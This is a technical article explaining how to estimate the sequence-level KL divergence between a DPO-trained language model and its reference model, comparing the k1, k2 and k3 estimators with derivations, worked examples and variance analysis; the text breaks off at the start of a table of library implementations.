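# Estimating the sequence-level KL divergence between a preference-tuned model and its reference

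## What sequence-level KL is, and why DPO does not report it

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. People who train language models use it to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, which is usually a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, or training to imitate example answers. The model is then trained further on human preferences, given as pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the one a person liked better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a common method for this further training, known as DPO. The method is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but DPO training does not require computing a KL divergence.

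The policy, π, is the preference-tuned model. The reference model, π_ref, is the model we compare it to, usually the fine-tuned model that DPO started from.

### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the part of the response that already exists, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a special token that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y is the product of these next-token probabilities:

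π(y|x) = π(y_1|s_1) · π(y_2|s_2) · … · π(y_T|s_T)

Here s_t is the prefix at step t (the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the response) and y_T is the end token. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes the end token's factor explicitly, because without it the product would be the probability that a response begins with these tokens, whatever comes after them.

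Such products are tiny. If every token has a probability of 0.3, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10^−105. So one works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and compares the two models on a response through its log-ratio:

log-ratio(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A log-ratio of 1 nat means the policy is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the reference to produce the response, and a negative log-ratio means the policy is less likely than the reference to produce it.

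The reverse KL is the mean log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), swaps the two models. It is the mean of log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the reference. It penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference, while the reverse KL penalizes it for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference (*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). Stored samples from the reference are enough for the forward KL, but the reverse KL requires fresh responses from the policy (Song, Swamy and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data*, 2024). The training objective uses the reverse KL, which is also what people normally mean by "the KL" of a tuned model.

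Both definitions apply to a single prompt, but the reported figure is an average over prompts. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes this average in its definition. The result therefore depends on which prompts are used, and it can hide large differences between them. If a policy has moved 2 nats on half the prompts and 40 on the other half, the average is 21 nats, which is far from the value for either half.

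Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how large a nat is. It draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A KL value measures how far a model has moved from its reference, and that movement may or may not have improved the model.

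### The chain rule, with a two-token check

The log of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Now average over responses from the policy, one step at a time. Hold the prefix s_t fixed and average the token log-ratio over the next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after that prefix, the next-token KL. Then average over the prefixes that the policy produces, and add up the steps:

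KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ], with the prefixes sampled from π

This is the chain rule. It also holds for responses of different lengths, because we can treat a finished response as repeating the end token forever with probability 1 under both models, and those extra steps add zero to the divergence.

A small example confirms this. Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, and every response has exactly two tokens. The reference generates each token with probability ½ at both positions. The policy generates A first with probability ¾. After an A, it generates A again with probability ¾, and after a B, it generates each token with probability ½.

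| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 9/16 | 1/4 | 0.8109 | 0.4561 |
| AB | 3/16 | 1/4 | −0.2877 | −0.0539 |
| BA | 1/8 | 1/4 | −0.6931 | −0.0866 |
| BB | 1/8 | 1/4 | −0.6931 | −0.0866 |

The last column adds up to 0.229 nats. The chain rule gives the same total. The first token contributes ¾ · log(1.5) + ¼ · log(0.5) = 0.1308. The second contributes 0.1308 if the first token was A, which happens ¾ of the time, and nothing if it was B, so its average contribution is ¾ · 0.1308 = 0.0981. The total is 0.1308 + 0.0981 = 0.229.

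The weight of ¾ has to come from the policy. Taking the prefixes from the reference, where A comes first only half the time, would give 0.196 even with correct next-token KLs. That value is neither the reverse KL nor the forward KL (0.216). A single response's log-ratio can be far from the mean in either direction, and three of the four in the table are negative, although the divergence can never be negative.

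### Why nobody computes the exact sum

With two tokens there are four responses. Song and colleagues trained summarization models that could write up to 53 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are roughly 10^249 possible responses of that full length. Without a length limit, the set of responses is infinite.

The chain rule breaks the sequence-level KL into next-token KLs, each of which is easy to compute as a sum over the vocabulary because both models' probabilities are already available. But these must be averaged over prefixes, and there are about as many prefixes as responses. The exact value can be computed only when the prefixes fall into a few groups whose members behave identically. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses such a case as a test bed, with binary sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on how many ones have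 come so far. All prefixes of a given length with the same count have the same next-symbol distribution, so the KL has a closed form. A neural language model's next-token distribution can depend on every token in the prefix and on their order, so its prefixes can't be grouped this way, and the KL has to be estimated from sampled responses.

### The objective has a KL term, the DPO loss has four log-probabilities

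Before DPO, the standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One first fits a reward model r(x, y) to the labelled pairs, then trains the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the responses come from the policy and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. The training loop samples responses anyway, and the usual implementation subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's reward. So an RLHF run produces an estimate of its own KL as a by-product.

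DPO gets rid of the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the known solution of the objective above, which is the reference reweighted by reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all responses and just as far out of reach as the exact KL. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log-ratio(y) + β · log Z(x), with the log-ratio taken for π_opt. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which a person prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference of rewards enters, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the two Z terms cancel. Replacing π_opt with the model in training and maximizing the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss for one pair:

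loss = −log σ( β · [ log-ratio(y_w) − log-ratio(y_l) ] )

The chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l come from a stored dataset. Evaluating the loss takes four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. The policy never generates a response, so this computation does not give the reverse KL, which is an average over the policy's own responses.

The bracket is also a difference, so it does not determine either log-ratio on its own. The margin is 50 nats if the chosen response has a log-ratio of +25 and the rejected one −25, but also if they have log-ratios of −20 and −70, and the loss is identical. In the second case, the policy has lowered the probability of both responses, so it must have raised the probability of others, which do not appear in the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that, because the loss rewards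 improvement relative to the reference, a policy can lower it while still giving the rejected response the higher probability.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a toy case in which the loss does not determine the policy. There are three possible responses and two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the reverse. Any policy that gives these two responses equal probability minimizes the loss, however much it puts on the third. Suppose the reference gives the third response a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly. A policy identical to this reference has a KL of 0. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on the third response and splits the rest evenly has the same DPO loss, but its KL is close to log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

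### β is a setting, realized KL an outcome

The symbol β has a different role in each formula, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It multiplies the divergence in the RLHF objective but scales the margin between two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so a DPO run's β does not measure how far the model moved.

Even in RLHF, β gives at most an upper bound on the KL. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy that maximizes the objective has a KL of at most 2R/β. The reference has no KL penalty, so the best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference does. Its reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its penalty, β times the KL, can be no more than 2R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20 nats, and the actual KL could be anywhere below that.

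For DPO they prove that no such ceiling exists in general. If the reference gives some response zero probability, a policy can match the true rewards almost perfectly on the responses the reference does produce and still have infinite reverse KL, because it gives the missing response a little probability. Real language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so infinite KL is a limiting case, but a response with a tiny reference probability can still contribute a very large log-ratio. When they added a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to the DPO loss, the measured divergence fell at both model sizes they tried, which suggests that plain DPO had constrained it only weakly.

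Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the labels. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their preferences only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β. The same thing can happen in a small sample even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response and the dataset has three independent labels for the pair, all three agree about half the time. In practice, training stops long before the optimum, so the KL depends on the stopping point as well as β.

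Measurements support this. In the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task at seven values of β. The final KL did depend on β, but the smallest model reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings, and KL kept rising within a single pass through the data while β stayed fixed. People still often report β instead of KL when they describe a run. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives about 0.1 as the common choice and plots benchmark scores against β from 0.2 down to 0.002, with standard DPO at its best near 0.02. This helps someone choose β, but finding out how far any of those models moved from the reference would require measuring the KL. The original DPO paper did this for its own runs, computing the average reward and average sequence-level KL on a set of test prompts every 100 training steps.

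People use the measured KL to weigh reward against drift from the reference model, since a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger divergence. They also use it to set a KL budget that guards against overoptimization, where further training on an imperfect proxy for quality lowers actual quality. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a budget that should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

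Sequence-level KL can be estimated in four ways. The most direct is to sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios. RLHF code often applies one of three short formulas, k1, k2 and k3, to the same samples, where k2 and k3 are meant to reduce variance. A third way replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact next-token KL at that step and sums along the response. The fourth needs the least compute because it does no sampling and uses the log-ratios on the chosen and rejected responses already in the preference dataset.

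## Averaging log-ratios over sampled responses

Averaging the log-ratios of responses sampled from the policy gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the reverse KL. Schulman (2020) named this estimator k1 in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. Shah and colleagues note that early RLHF work used it for the KL penalty.

### The procedure

With N prompts and M responses per prompt, the steps are:

1. Choose N prompts of the kind the measurement is meant to cover.
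2. For each prompt, sample M responses from the policy, token by token, until the end token. Use the policy's own next-token probabilities, which means temperature 1 and no top-k or top-p filtering (settings that exclude unlikely tokens).
3. Keep the token IDs and run the same IDs through both models. For each model, add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, including the end token.
4. Subtract the reference's total from the policy's total. This is the log-ratio of the response.
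5. Average the M log-ratios for each prompt, then average the N results.

In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sampled this way for several published models, using 512 prompts per comparison and responses of up to 256 tokens. They drew 4,000 responses per prompt from a small GPT-2 model and 100 per prompt from chat models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They gave both models in each comparison identical token IDs. This matters because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and each way has its own probability.

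The average is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true KL. Each response comes from π(·|x), so the expected log-ratio of one response is, by definition, the reverse KL for that prompt. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the result holds for any number of responses. It also holds however the policy was trained, and the estimator has no constant to tune.

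k1 also needs only one probability from each model at every step, whereas an exact next-token KL needs 50,000 from each if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Schulman gives this as a reason to work with samples, because the code only has to store the log-probability of each sampled token.

### Two sources of error

The average varies for two reasons. The policy has moved further on some prompts than on others, and responses to the same prompt have different log-ratios. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of variation for benchmark scores, and the same split works here. Let τ² be the variance of the KL across prompts. Let σ² be the variance of the log-ratio among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Then

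(standard error)² = τ²/N + σ²/(N·M)

More responses per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

In the earlier example, the policy has moved 2 nats on half the prompts and 40 on the other half, so the KL has a standard deviation of 19 nats across prompts. If σ² is 42, about what the approximation below predicts, then sampling 100 responses to each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 1.90 nats. Sampling the same total number of responses, but one to each of 10,000 prompts, reduces it to 0.20 nats. When enough prompts are available, one response per prompt is always the most efficient.

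Treating the 10,000 responses to 100 prompts as independent would also give 0.20, about a tenth of the true error. Benchmarks whose questions come in related groups have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that allowed for the groups were in some cases more than three times the naive ones. The easy way to avoid this underestimate is to compute one average per prompt, take the standard deviation of those N averages, and divide by √N. The result includes both sources of error, so there is no need to estimate τ and σ separately.

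When only the prompts at hand matter, for example when two groups measure the same model on the same test set, τ drops out of the standard error, which becomes σ/√(N·M). Estimating σ requires at least two responses per prompt.

To compare the KL of two policies, it helps to use the same prompts for both and compute the standard error of the prompt-by-prompt differences. If both policies have moved far from the reference on the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions. When two typical models answer separate sets of questions, with one answer per question, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 percentage points. Using the same questions and averaging several answers to each reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

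### Why the variance is about twice the KL

For a single prompt, the variance of the log-ratio is tied to the KL itself. Write L for the log-ratio of a response sampled from the policy and K for its mean, the true KL. The ratio π_ref/π is then e^(−L), and its mean over the policy's responses is

E[π_ref/π] = Σ_y π(y|x) · π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) = 1

Suppose the log-ratio L is normally distributed with mean K and variance s². The mean of e^(−L) is then e^(−K + s²/2). This mean must equal 1, so s² = 2K.

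The average of n responses therefore has a standard deviation of √(2K/n). Dividing by K gives the relative error:

relative error = √(2/(n·K))

The average is negative when it falls more than K below its mean. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, the probability of this is

P(average < 0) = Φ(−√(n·K/2))

The same formulas hold for a fixed set of prompts with the same number of responses to each, if n is the total number of responses and K is the average KL over the prompts.

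| True KL (nats) | Relative error of one response | Responses needed for 10% error | Chance that one response is negative | Chance that the average of 100 is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,000% | 40,000 | 48% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 200% | 400 | 31% | 3 in 10 million |
| 6.76 | 54% | 30 | 3% | negligible |
| 45 | 21% | 5 | 1 in a million | negligible |

k1 has a reputation for high variance, and the table shows where this comes from. Schulman writes that the log-ratio is negative for half of the samples, which is nearly true when the KL is 0.005. This is the situation during reinforcement learning when one compares a policy with its own version from a step earlier. A finished DPO model is often several nats or more from its reference, and a few dozen responses are then enough for a usable estimate.

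Schulman tested k1 on two normal distributions, whose log-ratio is also normal, so his results match the formula exactly. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL when the KL was 0.005 and twice the true KL when it was 0.5.

Results from language models are also close to the formula. Amini and colleagues used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They estimated its KL at 6.76 nats from 512 prompts with one response each, and report a standard deviation of 0.16. If this is the standard deviation of the 512-prompt average, the standard deviation for a single response is 0.16 × √512, or about 3.6 nats, and the formula predicts 3.7. Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model they trained themselves and found a KL of 6.69 nats. They report standard deviations of 3.32 nats for one response, 1.49 for the average of five and 1.05 for the average of ten.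 The formula's prediction for one response, 3.66, is about 10% too high. The standard deviation falls as 1/√M, where M is the number of responses averaged, so these figures cover only the variation among responses to the same prompt.

There are two reasons to expect this agreement. First, a log-ratio is a sum over many tokens, and such sums are often roughly normal, although the tokens of a response are not independent. Second, when the two models are close, the result doesn't require a normal distribution. For small L, e^(−L) is approximately 1 − L + L²/2. Since e^(−L) has mean 1, the mean of L must be about half the mean of L², which makes the variance about 2K. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves this, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the largest log-ratio. In the two-token example from the previous section, the log-ratio takes only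 three values, but its variance of 0.453 is still close to twice the KL, 0.458.

### Where the approximation fails

At large K, the argument depends on responses that almost never occur. If L is normal, most of the mean of π_ref/π comes from responses with log-ratios near −K, which are √(2K) standard deviations below the average. That distance is 3.7 standard deviations at a KL of 6.76 and 9.5 at a KL of 45. No practical sample would include responses 9.5 standard deviations out, so a set of log-ratios can look normal and still have a variance far from 2K.

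In an extreme case from Re and colleagues, the policy generates two responses with probability ½ each. The reference gives each of them probability ¼ and puts the remaining ½ on a response the policy never generates. Every sampled log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the variance is zero instead of 1.39, and a single response gives the exact KL. The mean of π_ref/π is ½ rather than 1 because the reference puts only half of its probability on responses the policy can generate.

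Skewed log-ratios cause more trouble. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference half the time and gives one fixed response the other half, and the reference assigns that response a probability of 10^−40. The fixed response has a log-ratio of about 91.4 nats, and nearly all the others have log ½, or −0.69. The KL is about 45 nats, yet half of all single responses have a negative log-ratio, while the normal approximation predicts one in a million. Drawing more samples quickly fixes this, because the average log-ratio of ten responses is negative only if the fixed response never appears, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

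The problem is worse if the unusual response is rare. A response that the policy gives one time in a thousand, with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats, adds 1 nat to the KL, but a sample of 100 responses will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimate and the standard error computed from the sample are then both close to zero, so there is no warning. The estimator is still unbiased, because the occasional sample that includes the response gives a value near 10. One should therefore look at a histogram of the log-ratios as well as their average, and be suspicious if a few responses account for much of the total.

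The lower tail can't distort the average as badly. For any two models, the chance that the log-ratios of n independent responses from the policy average −t or lower is at most e^(−n·t). The product of the n ratios π_ref/π is positive and has a mean of at most 1, and it equals e^(n·t) when the log-ratios average −t. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches e^(n·t) with a probability of at most e^(−n·t). *PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) lists the logarithmic form of this inequality among its standard lemmas.

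The lower-tail responses that Amini and colleagues found were negative film reviews, which the reference was much more likely to generate than the policy. Such responses have little effect on k1, since one that is a million times likelier under the reference has a log-ratio of only −13.8. The same response contributes about a million to k3, which contains the ratio itself.

### When a negative estimate can be noise

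A negative estimate may be due to sampling noise rather than a mistake, even though the true KL divergence is never negative. Under the normal approximation, the probability of a negative estimate depends only on n·K, the number of responses times the true KL. If n·K is 0.5, as with 100 responses and a KL of 0.005, the estimate is negative 31% of the time. The probability falls below 1% once n·K is above about 11.

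Only the sampling of responses can make the estimate negative. The true KL is at least zero on every prompt, so its average is at least zero whichever prompts are chosen.

An average log-ratio of −0.003 over 100 responses is unremarkable if the policy is still very close to its reference. If other evidence suggests that the policy is tens of nats away, even a slightly negative average over a few hundred responses needs an explanation other than sampling noise. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of larger negative averages without assuming a normal distribution. Whatever the true KL is, the probability of an average of −0.1 or lower over 100 responses is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

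### Responses from another sampler

The usual explanation for a clearly negative average is that the responses did not come from the policy being scored. Suppose they came from some other distribution q. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

E_q[log π − log π_ref] = E_q[log q − log π_ref] − E_q[log q − log π] = KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π)

provided both divergences are finite. The average thus measures how much further q is from the reference than from the policy. If q is the policy, the second term is zero and the first is the reverse KL. If q is closer to the reference than to the policy, the result is negative, and taking more samples only makes the negative value more precise. If q is the reference itself, the result is minus the forward KL.

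The two-token example shows that the estimate can be too low or too high. Its true reverse KL is 0.229 nats. Responses sampled from the reference give an average of −0.216. A sampler that always picks the policy's most likely next token produces AA every time and gives 0.811, more than three times the true value, with no variation between samples. Smaller changes to the sampling temperature also change q, as can differences between the software that generates the responses and the software that scores them.

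The sign of k1 can reveal this problem, which is an advantage over estimators that can't be negative. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for an implementation of k3, warns that the function is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies. For tokens from any other source, the result is still nonnegative but doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. A positive k1 value doesn't guarantee correct sampling either, as the 0.811 shows.

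If q is known, one can correct for it by multiplying each log-ratio by π(y|x)/q(y|x) before averaging. Amini and colleagues give this formula for reinforcement learning, where the responses often come from a slightly older version of the policy. The correction requires q to give nonzero probability to every response the policy can generate. Each weight is also a product over all the tokens of a response, and Shah and colleagues note that the weights have high variance for long responses. The correction is rarely needed for a finished DPO model, since one can sample new responses from the policy itself.

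## The low-variance formulas in RLHF code

To reduce the variance of k1, Schulman described two other formulas, k2 and k3, that are non-negative for every sample. Both use the same two log-probabilities as k1, so switching takes one line of code. k3 is now a common option in reinforcement-learning libraries. It works well for the small divergences on which Schulman tested it. At the larger divergences that DPO can produce, k3 is far noisier than k1 when applied to whole responses. Libraries avoid most of this problem by applying k3 to one token at a time.

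### How k2 and k3 work

Write r for π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), where y is a response sampled from the policy. The three formulas are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to produce a response, r is ½ and the formulas give 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. If the reference is twice as likely, they give −0.693, 0.240 and 0.307.

Schulman had been using k2 in his own code. The intuition is that every sample indicates how far apart the two models are, whichever of them makes the sample more likely. k2 is a biased estimator of the KL divergence, but the bias is small when the models are close. Schulman explains this with f-divergences, a family of measures that average a convex function f of the ratio r. Choosing f(r) = −log r gives the KL divergence, and choosing f(r) = ½(log r)² gives the mean of k2. For two nearby distributions, every smooth f-divergence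 is approximately the same quadratic function of the difference in their parameters, multiplied by f''(1). Both choices of f have f''(1) = 1, so the KL divergence and the mean of k2 agree to second order. Although ½(log r)² is convex only for r below e, the argument needs only its curvature at r = 1.

k3 removes the bias. It starts from k1 and adds a quantity whose mean is known to be zero, which statisticians call a control variate. If this quantity tends to be high when k1 is low, the two fluctuations partly cancel. The ratio r has a mean of 1 over the policy's responses, so r − 1 has a mean of zero, and

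k1 + λ(r − 1)

is unbiased for any fixed λ. Schulman notes that one could choose λ to minimize the variance, but that the resulting expression depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. He chooses λ = 1 for a different reason. The logarithm lies below its tangent at r = 1, so log r is never greater than r − 1, and k3 is the gap between the two. It can therefore never be negative.

The same construction gives a non-negative estimator of the forward KL, r log r − (r − 1), which also uses samples from the policy. In principle, one could then estimate the KL in both directions from a single set of responses.

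### A test on small divergences

Schulman's test on normal distributions also included k2 and k3. All the distributions had a standard deviation of 1. The means were 0.1 apart in one case, for a true KL of 0.005, and 1 apart in the other, for a true KL of 0.5. His code draws 10 million samples. He reports the bias and the standard deviation of a single sample as multiples of the true KL.

| True KL | Measure | k1 | k2 | k3 |
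|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Bias | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Standard deviation | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | Bias | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 is 14 times that of k3, so a 10% error takes about 200 samples with k3 and 40,000 with k1. At a KL of 0.5, the standard deviation of k3 is only 15% lower than that of k1.

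Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2, because it had lower spread and no bias. People also repeat the phrase as a reason to prefer k3 to k1. For that comparison, the trend in the table matters more than either row alone.

The normal approximation, in which the log-ratio has mean K and variance 2K, allows us to continue the table to larger divergences:

| Formula | Mean | Variance |
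|---|---|---|
| k1 | K | 2K |
| k2 | K + K²/2 | 2K² + 2K³ |
| k3 | K | e^(2K) − 1 − 2K |

The variance of k3 is the variance of r plus the variance of the log-ratio plus twice their covariance. The mean of r² is e^(2K), so the variance of r is e^(2K) − 1. The log-ratio has a variance of 2K, and its covariance with r is −2K, so the total is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K.

These formulas reproduce Schulman's results, where the true KL, K, is 0.005 in one case and 0.5 in the other. They give standard deviations of 1.42 and 1.70 times the true KL for k3, and 1.42 and 1.73 times for k2. The predicted bias of k2, as a fraction of the true KL, is K/2, or 0.0025 and 0.25.

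### At the size of divergence DPO produces

For small K, the variance of k3 is close to 2K², much less than k1's 2K. But k3's variance grows exponentially with K, while k1's grows linearly. The two variances are equal when e^(2K) = 1 + 4K, at K ≈ 0.63 nats. Above that, k1 is the better estimator. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues trained with DPO has a KL of 6.76 nats, more than ten times that threshold.

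| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 | Mean of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 6.76 | 3.7 | 863 | 29.6 |

When the true KL is 6.76 nats, k1 needs about 30 responses to reach a 10% error, and k3 needs about 1.6 million. k2 has a moderate standard deviation of 27 nats, but with more samples its average approaches 29.6 nats, more than four times the true value.

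In practice, k3's enormous variance often makes the estimate slightly too low. Half of the mean of r comes from responses with log-ratios below −6.76, which make up only about one response in 8,500. A sample of 512 responses has a 94% chance of containing none, in which case the k3 estimate is about half a nat too low on average and nothing in the sample looks unusual. When such a response does appear, it adds at least 855 nats to the sum and raises the sample average by at least 1.7 nats.

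The figure of 863 depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least reliable. A weaker bound holds without the normal approximation. The mean of r² over the policy's responses equals the mean of r over the reference's responses, which by Jensen's inequality is at least e^F, where F is the forward KL. The variance of r is therefore at least e^F − 1. If the forward KL is also 6.76 nats, r has a standard deviation of at least 29. The log-ratio term in k3 can cancel some of this variation, but the standard deviation of k3 for one response is still at least about 26 nats, seven times that of k1.

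The bound also shows that k3 causes trouble when the policy has nearly stopped producing responses that the reference often gives, because the forward KL is then large. If the policy has only added something new, using k3 does no harm. For the earlier policy that gives one fixed response half the time, the forward KL is only about 0.69 nats although the reverse KL is 45, and the standard deviation of k3 is 45 nats, slightly below k1's 46. DPO training lowers the relative probability of rejected responses, so it should suppress at least some responses that the reference often gives.

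### The best weight for the correction

k3 fails at large K because λ = 1 gives the correction too much weight. Under the normal approximation, the expression that Schulman found hard to calculate becomes simple. The variance of k1 + λ(r − 1) is

2K − 4Kλ + λ²(e^(2K) − 1)

which is lowest at

λ* = 2K / (e^(2K) − 1)

At this weight, the variance is 2K(1 − λ*), so λ* is also the fraction of k1's variance that the correction can remove. At a KL of 0.005, λ* is 0.995, which explains why λ = 1 did so well in the first test. At a KL of 0.5, λ* is 0.58, so even there k3 over-corrects. The best weight would give a standard deviation of 1.29 times the true KL, compared with 1.7 times for k3. At 0.63 nats, λ* is exactly ½, halfway between k1 (λ = 0) and k3 (λ = 1), so the two are equally noisy.

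At 6.76 nats, λ* is about 0.00002. The best possible correction of this form would reduce the variance by only 0.002%, so k1 is already practically as good as any member of the family. Estimating λ from the sampled responses instead of using a formula would not help, because even the optimal λ removes almost none of the variance.

### Applying k3 to one token at a time

The calculation above treats a whole response as one sample, but RLHF code normally applies k3 to tokens. It computes the ratio for each token,

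r_t = π_ref(y_t|s_t) / π(y_t|s_t)

and then r_t − 1 − log r_t, and adds these values along the response. Two models that differ by several nats over a response may differ by only a few hundredths of a nat at a typical token, and at that scale k3 performs very well.

The sum is still unbiased. After any prefix, r_t has a mean of 1 over the policy's next token, just as r does over whole responses. The correction r_t − 1 therefore has a mean of zero, and the mean of the token's k3 is the exact next-token KL after that prefix. By the chain rule, the expected sum is the sequence-level KL. Shah and colleagues give a similar proof.

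The two-token example shows that the two versions of k3 give different values for individual responses but have the same mean:

| Response | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3, whole response | k3, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 9/16 | 0.811 | 0.329 | 0.255 | 0.144 |
| AB | 3/16 | −0.288 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.379 |
| BA | 1/8 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| BB | 1/8 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
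| Mean | | 0.229 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.673 | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.099 |

With a KL this small, both versions are far less noisy than k1. The token-level version's advantage appears in longer responses. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed log-ratios, and each token contributes an equal share of the 6.76 nats. The summed k3 then has a standard deviation of 0.98 nats, so two responses would be enough for a 10% error. The standard deviation is 3.7 nats for k1 and 863 nats for k3 on the whole response.

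This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the divergence is spread evenly across tokens. If the same 6.76 nats came from just five tokens and the other 95 had identical probabilities under both models, each of the five would contribute 1.35 nats, which is above the crossover. The summed k3 would then have a standard deviation of 7.5 nats, twice that of k1. The benefit of working with tokens therefore depends on both the total divergence and how it is distributed along the response.

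A single token can also have a very large ratio. Suppose that after some prefix the reference gives a certain token a probability of 0.1, and training reduces this to one in a million while scaling up the other tokens' probabilities proportionally. The exact next-token KL is 0.105 nats. Nearly every sample will be one of the other tokens, for which r_t is 0.9. For these tokens, k1 gives the correct 0.105, but k3 gives 0.005, about a twentieth of the true value. One time in a million, the policy generates the suppressed token and k3 gives about 99,987 nats. k3 is unbiased because these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average to the exact KL, but no realistic sample will include the second.

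Comparing the summed k3 and k1 on the same responses is an easy check for this. The difference, k3 − k1, is the sum of the corrections r_t − 1, which should average zero. If k3 is clearly below k1, the sample is probably missing rare tokens with large ratios, or the responses came from a distribution other than the policy. Both estimates use log-probabilities that are already available, so there is no reason to compute only one.

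### What the libraries compute

Reinforcement learning libraries include KL functions that one can also apply to responses sampled from a finished DPO model. These functions differ in their formula, how they combine per-token values, and whether they cap large values.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* and *GRPO Trainer* document two trainers in the TRL library. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in early RLHF, and GRPO is a later variant that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. The table also covers verl, a library from ByteDance, and two implementations described in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.utils*.

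| Code | Formula | How it combines tokens | Cap on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, PPO | k1 by default, k3 optional | Sum over each response | None documented |
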